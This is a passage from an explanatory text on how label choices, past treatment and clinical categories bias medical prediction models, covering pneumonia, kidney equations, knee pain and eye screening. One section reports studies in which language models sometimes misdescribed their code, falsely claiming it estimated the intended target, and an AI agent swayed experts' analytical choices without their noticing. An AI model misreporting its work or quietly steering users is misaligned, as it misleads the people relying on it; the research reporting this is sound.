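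The case, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, is a clear example of decision dependency, and the conditions that produced it are common. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) says that most prediction models are built on data in which some patients have already had the treatment the model is supposed to guide.

### What untreated patients can show

Let X be what the hospital knows about a patient before the decision, T be whether the patient gets the intervention (1 if so, 0 if not), and Y be the recorded outcome. A model trained in the usual way estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome of similar patients under the care they received. Let Y(0) be the outcome a patient would have without the intervention. E[Y(0) | X] is the average of Y(0) among similar patients, whether or not they had the intervention. For a patient who did have it, Y(0) is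 counterfactual, meaning that it is the outcome of events that didn't happen.

The right quantity depends on the purpose. A manager forecasting next winter's deaths needs E[Y | X], as long as doctors keep treating patients as before. A doctor deciding who can safely do without intensive care needs E[Y(0) | X]. Invented figures for the pneumonia case show how much the two quantities can differ.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
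|---|---|---|
| Patients in intensive care | 900 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 36 (4%) | 5 (5%) |
| Patients on an ordinary ward | 100 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (20%) | 90 (10%) |
| **Deaths among all 1,000** | **56 (5.6%)** | **95 (9.5%)** |

A model trained on all 2,000 patients learns the bottom row and rates asthma as protective. A model trained only on ward patients learns that asthma doubles the risk. Under certain assumptions, the second model estimates the right quantity:

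E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step assumes that, among patients with the same X, those who went to intensive care would have fared the same without it as those who stayed on the ward. Statisticians call this conditional ignorability. The second step assumes consistency, which here means that a ward patient's recorded outcome is the outcome that patient has without intensive care.

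Developers can also weight each ward patient by one divided by the chance that such a patient stays on the ward. One in ten asthma patients stayed on the ward, so each of them counts ten times, and their 20 deaths become 200 per 1,000. Nine in ten of the others did, so each counts 10/9 times, and their 90 deaths become 100 per 1,000. The death rates are the same as before, but the weights make the ward patients resemble the whole group, which helps when a model is too simple to fit every kind of patient separately. A third method trains the model on everyone with T as an input, then sets T to 0 for each prediction.

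All three methods assume conditional ignorability, which cannot be confirmed from the records. Suppose doctors kept asthma patients on the ward only if they were breathing easily, and nobody recorded how easily they were breathing. Perhaps 8 of these 100 milder cases would die, even though 20% of all 1,000 patients would die without intensive care. The methods would then estimate the death rate for asthma patients without intensive care at 8%, and asthma would again look protective. As with selective labels, the error arises because the doctors used information that the model did not have.

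Some patients of every kind must also have gone untreated, a condition called overlap. If every asthma patient had gone to intensive care, the records would not show how asthma patients fare without it. Even if 100 had stayed on the ward and 20 of them had died, the true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. Finally, one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, which is doubtful when patients compete for the last intensive care bed.

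"Risk under equal care" also depends on which care everyone is assumed to get. If every patient in the table had gone to intensive care, the death rates would have been 4% with asthma and 5% without, so asthma patients would have had the lower risk. If none had gone, they would have had the higher risk. A hospital short of beds needs each group's death rate both with and without intensive care, because the difference is the benefit. Intensive care saves 16 of every 100 asthma patients and 5 of every 100 others.

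### A perfect record of the wrong outcome

Tal uses the asthma case to argue against the common idea that a model is accurate to the extent that its predictions match reliable labels. The labels in this case were reliable, and nobody suggests that the hospitals miscounted deaths. The model went wrong because doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care, but the labels recorded who died under unequal care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias.

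Better labels would not remove this problem. The care management software in the United States predicted cost when the aim was to find illness, so its developers could switch to a measure of health. The pneumonia model already predicted death, which was the outcome of interest, so there was no better variable to switch to. More data from the same hospital would not help, because its doctors would go on treating asthma patients differently. A standard fairness check that compares error rates between groups would not help either, because it would use the same labels.

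Tal's remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. Physicists define the second by the vibrations of radiation from a caesium atom that no outside field disturbs, but no laboratory can provide such an atom. They therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal, for instance by varying the density of the atoms and calculating what the frequency would be at zero density, and they report the remaining uncertainty. Tal wants developers of medical models to do the same, stating which conditions they would hold equal and how uncertain they are about outcomes under those conditions.

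The comparison is useful but makes the task look easier than it is. Physicists can change the density of atoms, and they have a good theory of what happens when they do. A hospital, as Tal acknowledges, cannot withhold intensive care from asthma patients to find out how many die. Hospitals also usually have only patchy knowledge of why doctors treated one patient and not another.

Tal argues that anyone who defends the usual approach by saying machine learning is only meant to predict what will happen is confusing the label with what the user wants to know. That defence would be fair for a model that forecasts deaths for a manager, but Caruana's team was building a model to decide who went into hospital. For that purpose, correcting the asthma prediction would make the model both fairer and more accurate, although it would match the recorded deaths less closely. Tal concludes that the supposed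 trade-off between accuracy and fairness depends partly on what a developer counts as accuracy.

### Predictions that doctors help to make true

Past treatment affected the model in the asthma case, and once a hospital uses a model, its predictions also change how patients are treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the people it was helping.

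A made-up example shows why the usual tests can miss this. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. Slow-growing tumours don't respond to treatment, so 60 patients in that group survive with or without it. When the centre stops treating fast-growing tumours, only 20 patients in the second group survive. The policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

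Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and it now treats only one group. Because outcomes change in just one group, whether AUROC rises or falls shows whether the model helped or harmed patients, but only if you know both the old and new treatment policies.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
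|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In their simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. The evidence consists of a proof and simulations, and includes no documented hospital case. Real policies are also rarely as clear-cut as "treat everyone". Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking in retrospect whether a model that nobody tested properly did harm.

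Calibration is more revealing in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. But a useful model loses calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if treatment did not change, or changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. A hospital that requires stable calibration would therefore reject any model that improves outcomes by changing treatment.

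*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to intensive care. One example involves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with failing lungs and a past stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a 0% chance for such patients. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital's records would not show it.

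A model that works well can appear to fail. If it warns that a patient with sepsis is about to develop dangerously low blood pressure, and staff prevent this with fluids and hydrocortisone, the warning counts as a false alarm. The more often staff succeed, the worse the model looks, and the hospital may switch it off. Retraining could be worse, because the new model might learn that patients with these warning signs are safe, the same mistake as in the asthma example. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice, so that a hospital can tell a failing model from a successful one.

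*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* offers a partial answer to self-fulfilling predictions. Developers could give less statistical weight to outcomes influenced by earlier decisions, and look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. In the ECMO example, however, those patients would be few, and their doctors probably saw some reason for hope that isn't in the records, in which case conditional ignorability would fail. The article accepts that discounting outcomes leaves less data to learn from, and that the resulting predictions might be no better than doctors' own self-fulfilling judgments.

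A prediction can also hinder learning without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes predictions that alter only how an outcome comes about. For example, a patient who would have died anyway may die because doctors expected the death and withdrew treatment. That patient looks the same in the records as one whom continued treatment would have saved.

The most reliable way to learn how a model affects patients is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign hospitals or teams to use the model or not and compare how their patients fare. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, and that the model may be out of date by the time they finish. The main alternative is to predict outcomes under a stated treatment. Unless the data come from a trial, this depends on the same assumptions as the pneumonia table.

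### When a language model writes the analysis

Data scientists increasingly ask language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write their code. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (November 2026), Jennifer Zhang and Amanda Coston tested how well these models handle decision dependency. They gave tasks from child welfare, health care and employment to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, testing six in August 2026 and five newer ones that September. Each prompt described the task, explained the dataset's columns, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code. The researchers wrote seven versions of the prompt, with different amounts of guidance, and sent each version to each model 30 times per dataset, which produced 9,240 answers.

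The health care task used synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released with their study of care management. The outcome was the cost of care, and the code was supposed to estimate what a patient's care would cost without the programme. Any of the three methods described for the pneumonia example counted as correct. Another language model scored the answers, and in the check on the newer models it agreed with one of the researchers about the code in 104 of 105 cases.

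| Guidance in the health care prompt | Correct code, first six models | Correct code, five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% |
| How the programme affects costs and when staff will use the predictions | 57% | 99% |
| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 67% | 99% |
| The same, with the target spelled out | 72% | 99% |
| The target in mathematical notation, with conditional ignorability | 96% | 100% |
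| An instruction to train only on untreated patients | 100% | 100% |
| Target, assumption and procedure together | 100% | 100% |

Across all three settings, the fullest prompt produced correct code in 99 to 100% of answers. The newer models nearly always produced correct code from just a plain description of the situation. They can evidently apply the method but seldom do so unprompted. In the employment setting, however, 78% of their answers were correct even without guidance. Zhang and Coston suspect this is because the employment data are famous in research on cause and effect and may have appeared in the models' training.

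The explanations were often better than the code. With no guidance, 40% of the newer models' health care answers acknowledged that the programme affects costs but did not account for this in the code. Of those 60 answers, 25 warned that the code did not estimate outcomes without the programme, which gives a careful reader a chance to fix it. Other answers gave false assurances, which are more dangerous. When the prompt described the situation in plain language, 8.1% of the first six models' answers across the three settings claimed to estimate the intended target when the code did not, or misdescribed the code. For the newer models, the figure was 0.15%.

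The models could also write correct code without giving the reasoning that justifies it. When the prompt told them to train on untreated patients, only 11% of the newer models' health care answers and 3% of the first six models' named any assumption behind the method. Nothing in the other answers would lead an analyst to ask why those patients went untreated.

Only about 0.9% of the patients in the health care data had joined the programme, so leaving them in would barely change most predictions, though it could matter more for the costliest patients if they joined more often. Zhang and Coston did not run the code, so they did not measure the size of the error. They also point out that code handling decision dependency correctly would still use cost as a stand-in for need.

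### Whether analysts would notice

Zhang and Coston advise analysts to state the target, the past decision and the training population in the prompt, and then to check which records the code uses. This works only if the analyst has a view of the problem that doesn't come from the language model. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested how far experts keep to their own views. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory service. The practitioners analysed the data with one of Anthropic's AI agents, which writes and runs code itself.

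Participants faced four analytical decisions, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip for each decision set which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. Participants didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report that the figure was 92% for the choice of outcome measure, the decision most like picking a label.

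The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but chance could plausibly explain the gap (p = 0.069). KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Neither point casts much doubt on a result as large as 86%.

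Most participants did not acknowledge this influence afterwards. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. If a hospital asked its data scientists to justify a label in writing, they might therefore give a language model's reasons as their own.

Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, because both options were defensible. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, though the people who worked without it may have differed in other ways. Training on treated and untreated patients alike, however, is wrong for some decisions, and experts might resist an agent that proposed it. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact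 of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, give some support for this. Among 20 professionals doing a data science test with an AI agent, those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less.

According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it agreed with them.

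## Sorting patients and diseases into categories

Categories usually come with the data, whereas an analyst has to choose a label, even if an AI agent influences the choice. Hospital records already include a race for each patient, a grade for each arthritic knee and a code for each illness, and a developer can use these categories without asking who defined them.

The boundaries between categories become fixed in stages. Researchers or officials draw one for a particular purpose, often from limited data. Laboratories and software firms adopt it because staff in different places need to record the same thing. Years later, a developer uses the recorded category as input to a model or as the standard for testing one, and few of the people involved have read the original reasoning. Ordinary tests give them no reason to read it, because the tests treat the category as correct. If developers score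 a model against radiologists' grades, for example, every disagreement counts as the model's error. Sepsis is unusual because hospitals can compare several rival definitions.

### Race in the kidney equations

Doctors grade kidney disease by how fast the kidneys filter waste out of the blood. Measuring this rate directly means putting a marker substance into the blood and tracking how quickly it clears. Laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. The more creatinine in the blood, the lower this estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). According to *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022), a normal value for adults under 60 is above 90 millilitres a minute. In the United States, adults on the kidney transplant list start to build up waiting time when their eGFR falls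 to 20 or when they begin dialysis. More waiting time generally means an earlier transplant.

An eGFR equation is a small prediction model. Researchers fitted the early ones to people whose kidney filtration they had measured. In the American data, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same filtration, so the equations raised the estimate for every Black patient. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) gives the increase as 21.2% in the 1999 equation and 15.9% in its 2009 successor. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers simplified the equation in 2000, adjusted its weights in 2006 and replaced it in 2009, keeping the race term each time.

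For a man with more than 0.9 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁹ × 0.993ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.159 if Black

and the equation that replaced it in 2021, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives in full, is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁰ × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ

Suppose two men of 60 both have a creatinine level of 3.4, and only one of them is Black.

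| | Black patient | Other patient |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR, 2009 equation | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| eGFR, 2021 equation | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20, 2009 equation | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20, 2021 equation | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Under the 2009 equation, the same blood test result qualified one man for waiting time but not the other. The Black patient would not qualify until his creatinine reached 3.6, which could take months or years. Poff describes a similar patient, whose eGFR was 22 with the race term and 19 without it.

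A developer who uses eGFR as an input inherits the assumptions in the laboratory's equation. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Britain's former ethnicity adjustment to eGFR as an example of bias that comes from clinical convention, regardless of how much data a developer has.

### The argument over removing it

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the race term, and in September 2021 it told laboratories to switch to the new equation. Researchers had refitted this equation without race instead of just deleting the 1.159 multiplier, which would have given both men an estimate of 18.5. Refitting lowered the estimates for Black patients and raised them for everyone else.

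The task force's report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, gives four reasons for its choice: the calculation leaves out race, its development included a diverse group of people, every laboratory could use it immediately, and its possible harms do not fall disproportionately on any one group. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the six criteria behind the decision. Agreement with measured filtration was one of them, and others included patient-centredness and consequences for care.

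Williams disputes the claim about harms. The 2009 equation overestimated filtration by an average of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The 2021 equation underestimates it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. The old equation did err in the direction its critics complained of, but the new one errs the other way for Black patients and widens the gap between the groups from 3.2 units to 7.5. These are averages over all levels of kidney function, so they don't show how far off either equation is near 20. Williams also cites a projection for the United States in which 5.51 million non-Black adults lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and another 4.59 million move to a milder stage, while 434,000 Black adults gain a diagnosis and 584,000 move to a more severe stage. Williams would prefer separate equations for Black and non-Black patients.

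Many critics of the race term argue that race is a social category and a poor guide to anyone's biology. Williams replies that a variable can improve a prediction whatever its origin, and that nobody objects to using age or sex. The usual biological explanation for the difference in creatinine is that Black Americans have more muscle on average, but the evidence is mixed. The difference remained after Hsu and colleagues adjusted for muscle mass, which they estimated by passing a weak current through the body. Williams blames the imprecise method and points to a French study in which muscle area on CT scans explained nearly all of the difference. Obayemi and colleagues call the muscle explanation a misconception.

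If Williams is right about muscle, race is a crude proxy for it. A slightly built Black woman gets the same percentage increase as a Black weightlifter. The category "Black" also covers different people in different places. According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, the Black participants in the American research were African Americans, while a European consortium recruited its Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. Williams accepts that the American adjustment does not fit people in several African countries, and suggests that they have less muscle than Black Americans. *CYSTATIN C* reports that Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation but leaves out the values for Black patients. A laboratory that followed this advice would report 18.5 for both men in the example.

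A blood test for cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter, could avoid much of this dispute. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C. The task force called for wider use of the test, but recommended the new creatinine equation for immediate use because most laboratories already measured creatinine.

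Until cystatin C testing is routine, someone has to decide which errors to accept. The non-Black patients who lose a diagnosis have an eGFR near 60, where a diagnosis mostly leads to monitoring and early treatment. A Black patient with an eGFR near 20 was losing time on the kidney transplant waiting list. Someone who thinks the second harm is much worse can accept a larger average error across the population, but that conflicts with Williams's aim of the least biased estimate for every patient.

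### Giving back the waiting time

Adopting the new equation did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. In July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based estimates from its waiting lists. That December its board ordered every kidney programme to identify Black patients on its list who would have qualified sooner without those estimates, based on their old test results, and to request an earlier start date for them.

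According to Poff, the network's committees had planned to make the review voluntary to spare large programmes the work, but most public commenters wanted it to be compulsory. Some members also wanted to exclude patients who had qualified through dialysis, because patients of any race can lose waiting time when they are referred late. The committees included these patients because an inflated estimate can itself delay a referral.

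By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's report on a national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy change and then levelled off. The study compared rates before and after the policy, so something else could have caused the rise. But ConsultantLive reports that transplants from deceased donors increased among Black candidates, while those from living donors did not change significantly. The policy should produce this pattern, because waiting time affects only the queue for deceased donors' kidneys.

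The transplant rate for non-Black patients did not change significantly either. That is a little surprising, since extra waiting time reorders the queue without adding kidneys. Transplants were increasing overall during the study, which may have hidden a small drop in the rate for non-Black patients.

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any extra time. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 patients whom the national system had identified as candidates for a correction. Only 109 received one, gaining from one month to 21 years. Another 104 had no suitable test result in the hospital's records, and others had died, left the list or already had a transplant. Some of the 104 had probably had blood tests elsewhere that the hospital could not find. Others may have learned of their disease only when they needed emergency dialysis, and so had no earlier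 test to recalculate.

### Lung function

Lung tests used race in a similar way. A patient blows into a machine, and the clinic compares the volume of air with a predicted value for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For years the predicted values were lower for Black people, so a Black patient had to have weaker lungs than a White patient to count as impaired. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of reference values for everyone.

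Suppose a clinic diagnoses impairment below 80% of the predicted value. Suppose also that the old prediction was 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, and that the new prediction is 3.7 for both. A Black man who blows 2.9 litres goes from 85% to 78% of his predicted value and is now diagnosed with impairment. A White man who blows 3.1 litres goes from 78% to 84%, so he no longer has the diagnosis.

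Whether a diagnosis helps a patient depends on how it is used. It could bring the Black man earlier treatment or a disability payment, but it could also disqualify him from working as a firefighter, or lead a surgeon to decide that he is too weak for an operation to remove lung cancer. The White man could lose a disability payment but become eligible for the firefighting job. A lower estimate from the kidney equation clearly helps someone waiting for a transplant, but the lung test has so many uses that no single set of reference values favours the same people in all of them.

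### Grading a painful knee

A severity grade can disadvantage a group even if its criteria don't refer to that group. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. If the grade captures everything wrong with the joint, the extra pain must come from outside the knee, for example from stress.

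In 2021 a team that included Obermeyer tested this assumption by changing the label from the radiologist's grade to the patient's pain. The team used 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each observation paired an X-ray with a pain score from a patient questionnaire, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100. The team trained a neural network on 2,877 of the patients and tested it on the other 1,295. With pain as the label, the network could learn from anything in the X-ray that went with pain, rather than at best reproducing what radiologists already look for.

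The team then fitted this equation to the test patients:

pain score = a + b × (1 if Black) + c × severity

Here b is the difference in pain between Black and other patients whose knee disease is equally severe. The gap was 10.6 points without adjusting for severity, 9.7 after adjusting for the radiologist's grade, and 6.1 after adjusting for the network's prediction. The team repeated this comparison for income and education.

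| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Explained by the standard grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The network learned more than patients' race, because it predicted pain better than the standard grade did even among patients of the same race. But race could still account for part of the 43%. The network may have recognised Black patients from their X-rays and simply predicted more pain for them, which would shrink the gap without revealing anything about their knees.

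The team also retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that they report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team concludes that diverse training data helped the network find causes of pain that the grade misses. Some of the difference could also come from the network recognising race, so a fifth is the safer estimate of how much of the gap comes from the knee.

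The grade matters because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The team simulated a rule under which doctors consider surgery for patients with both severe pain and severe disease. When the team replaced the grade with the network's score, keeping the number of knees rated severe the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. Nobody knows whether the extra patients would benefit from an operation. The team could not tell which features of the X-ray the network used, and the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grade. The network is therefore more useful as evidence that the grade misses something than as a guide to who needs surgery.

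### Which groups an audit compares

The knee team knew which patients to compare because earlier studies had found the gap in pain. A hospital that checks a new model for unfairness has to choose the groups itself. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health care AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 90% grouped patients by protected characteristics, mostly sex, race and age. Only 19% used socioeconomic factors such as income or insurance, 14% used clinical factors such as other illnesses, and 5% used features of the hospital or scanner. None used disability, although many laws protect it.

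Discrimination law explains part of this pattern, and convenience probably explains much of the rest, since most datasets already record sex and race. Researchers still have to choose how to define these categories. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a review by Abdu and colleagues that found 14 ways of classifying race in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness, none of which matched the US census.

Mahamadou and colleagues also asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools that Stanford Health Care was considering. One question was whether any patients were more likely than others to be harmed, and the answers produced 11 groups.

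| Tool | What it does | Groups the interviewees named |
|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Predicts when a repeat blood test will show no change, so that doctors can skip it | Patients on blood thinners, chemotherapy or dialysis; patients with few platelets; long-stay patients; patients with conditions such as cancer or sepsis |
| HeartRead | Uses ECGs to find patients who may have a rare thickening of the heart muscle | Young Black athletes |
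| SendOff | Predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days | Patients with limited English; patients who are poor or have unstable housing; patients from outside Stanford; patients with conditions such as mental illness or diabetes |

The interviewees could often explain how the harm would occur. One clinician described a patient who has recently bled from the gut and is restarting a blood thinner. The patient's blood count has been stable, so LabAlert might suggest skipping the next test, but the clinician would want several more days of checks in case the bleeding returned. A HeartRead developer pointed out that an ECG pattern that suggests disease in someone of northern European descent can be normal in a young African-American football player. An audit by race alone could miss this, because young athletes would be a small part of the Black group.

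These are mostly predictions by people who know the work. The interviews did not measure whether the tools did worse for the groups those people named. Not every group was at risk of harm, since one developer mentioned long-stay patients because they stood to gain most from fewer blood tests. But there is evidence that audits by protected characteristics can miss real failures. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Brown-Mulry and colleagues, which found that a breast screening system cleared by American regulators performed evenly across race, ethnicity and age, but worse for some kinds of image and tumour.

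A hospital can't check every group that anyone suggests. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 patients in the clinic with the nurse speak little English, and four of them have an unplanned admission. If the model flags three of the four, its sensitivity for the group is 75%, and one more missed patient would lower it to 50%. The clinic would need several years of data to distinguish a real problem from chance. It makes sense to start with the groups for which someone can describe a plausible way the model would fail.

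An audit must also choose what to compare between groups. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 measures of fairness, 48 of which assess a model's performance against the recorded outcomes. An audit that used one of these on the care management software, with cost as the outcome, could have compared the right groups and still found little wrong. The other 15 do not use the recorded outcomes and instead compare, for example, the share of each group that a model flags. By that standard, even a perfectly accurate model looks unfair if a disease is more common in one group.

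None of the 73 studies compared patients by how well they spoke English. SendOff's interviewees worried that patients who spoke little English might misread their discharge instructions, take their medicines incorrectly and end up back in hospital. Hospitals do not reliably record who needs an interpreter or has nowhere stable to live, so these comparisons are often impossible. Mahamadou and colleagues suggest asking staff and patients which few extra facts matter most for a particular tool, then collecting them.

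## Choosing the input data and the training cases

Asking staff which patients need an interpreter would add information to the data. Developers alter the data in many other ways before training. They discard poor images, write extra examples when real ones are scarce, find healthy people to compare with the sick, and decide which variables to include. These decisions affect which patients a system can help, though most of them look routine.

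### Refusing unclear photographs

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for it each year. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the country has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the result can take ten weeks. Google's system detects signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and can return a result in under ten minutes.

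In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the use of an eye-screening system in 11 Thai clinics. Over eight months, they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them about the work. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and MIT Technology Review reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. At first, a rejected image meant an automatic referral to an eye specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and they lost time retaking or editing them.

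The system refused to grade unclear images as a safety measure. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that a blur or a dark patch can hide the features needed for a definite result. If the system graded such an image, it could send home someone who was losing their sight.

Earlier data suggest that the system was often right to refuse. Its validation on images from Thailand's national programme, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), measured accuracy on 25,326 images, all of them gradable. The supplement to the preprint, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), reports that the system refused to grade 3,356 of 29,943 images for retinopathy (11%), and local graders refused 9%. Specialists reviewed 603 of the images that the graders had accepted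 and the system had refused, and judged 547 of them ungradable. So some of the nurses in the later study may have been wrong to think their pictures were gradable. But the refusal rate in their clinics was about twice as high as in the validation, and no one could have predicted that from the system's accuracy on gradable images.

Google kept the quality standard during the study, but when the system refused an image, eye specialists now reviewed it with the patient's records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) then reported results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients for disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight.

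Refusals have remained common elsewhere. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients the same system had screened in Tamil Nadu. The system refused 20.9% of their images, whereas ophthalmologists considered 13.1% ungradable. It refused 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients, possibly because older people more often have cloudy eyes and pupils that do not open fully. Brant and colleagues say that the developers set the quality threshold to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose its own. A stricter threshold improves the reported accuracy, but it also means that more older people have to travel a second time.

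The German study *Customizing AI‐based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared IDx-DR, which gives no result for an image it rates as poor, with RetCAD, which marks the image as poor but scores it anyway. The researchers photographed 1,716 patients at a diabetes centre without using drops to widen their pupils, and an ophthalmologist then examined every patient. The researchers also tried RetCAD with a lower threshold for referral.

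| | IDx-DR | RetCAD | RetCAD, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a result | 571 | 98 | 98 |
| Sensitivity among patients with a result | 90% | 70% | 94% |
| Sensitivity among all patients | 53% | 60% | 80% |
| Patients referred | 900 | 369 | 766 |
| Severe cases missed | 2 | 13 | 2 |

Sensitivity here is for more-than-mild retinopathy. The third row counts every patient without a result as missed, which is too harsh if clinics refer them all, as assumed in the last two rows. With the lower threshold, RetCAD missed as few severe cases as IDx-DR and needed fewer referrals. But Poschkamp and colleagues chose that threshold using the same patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

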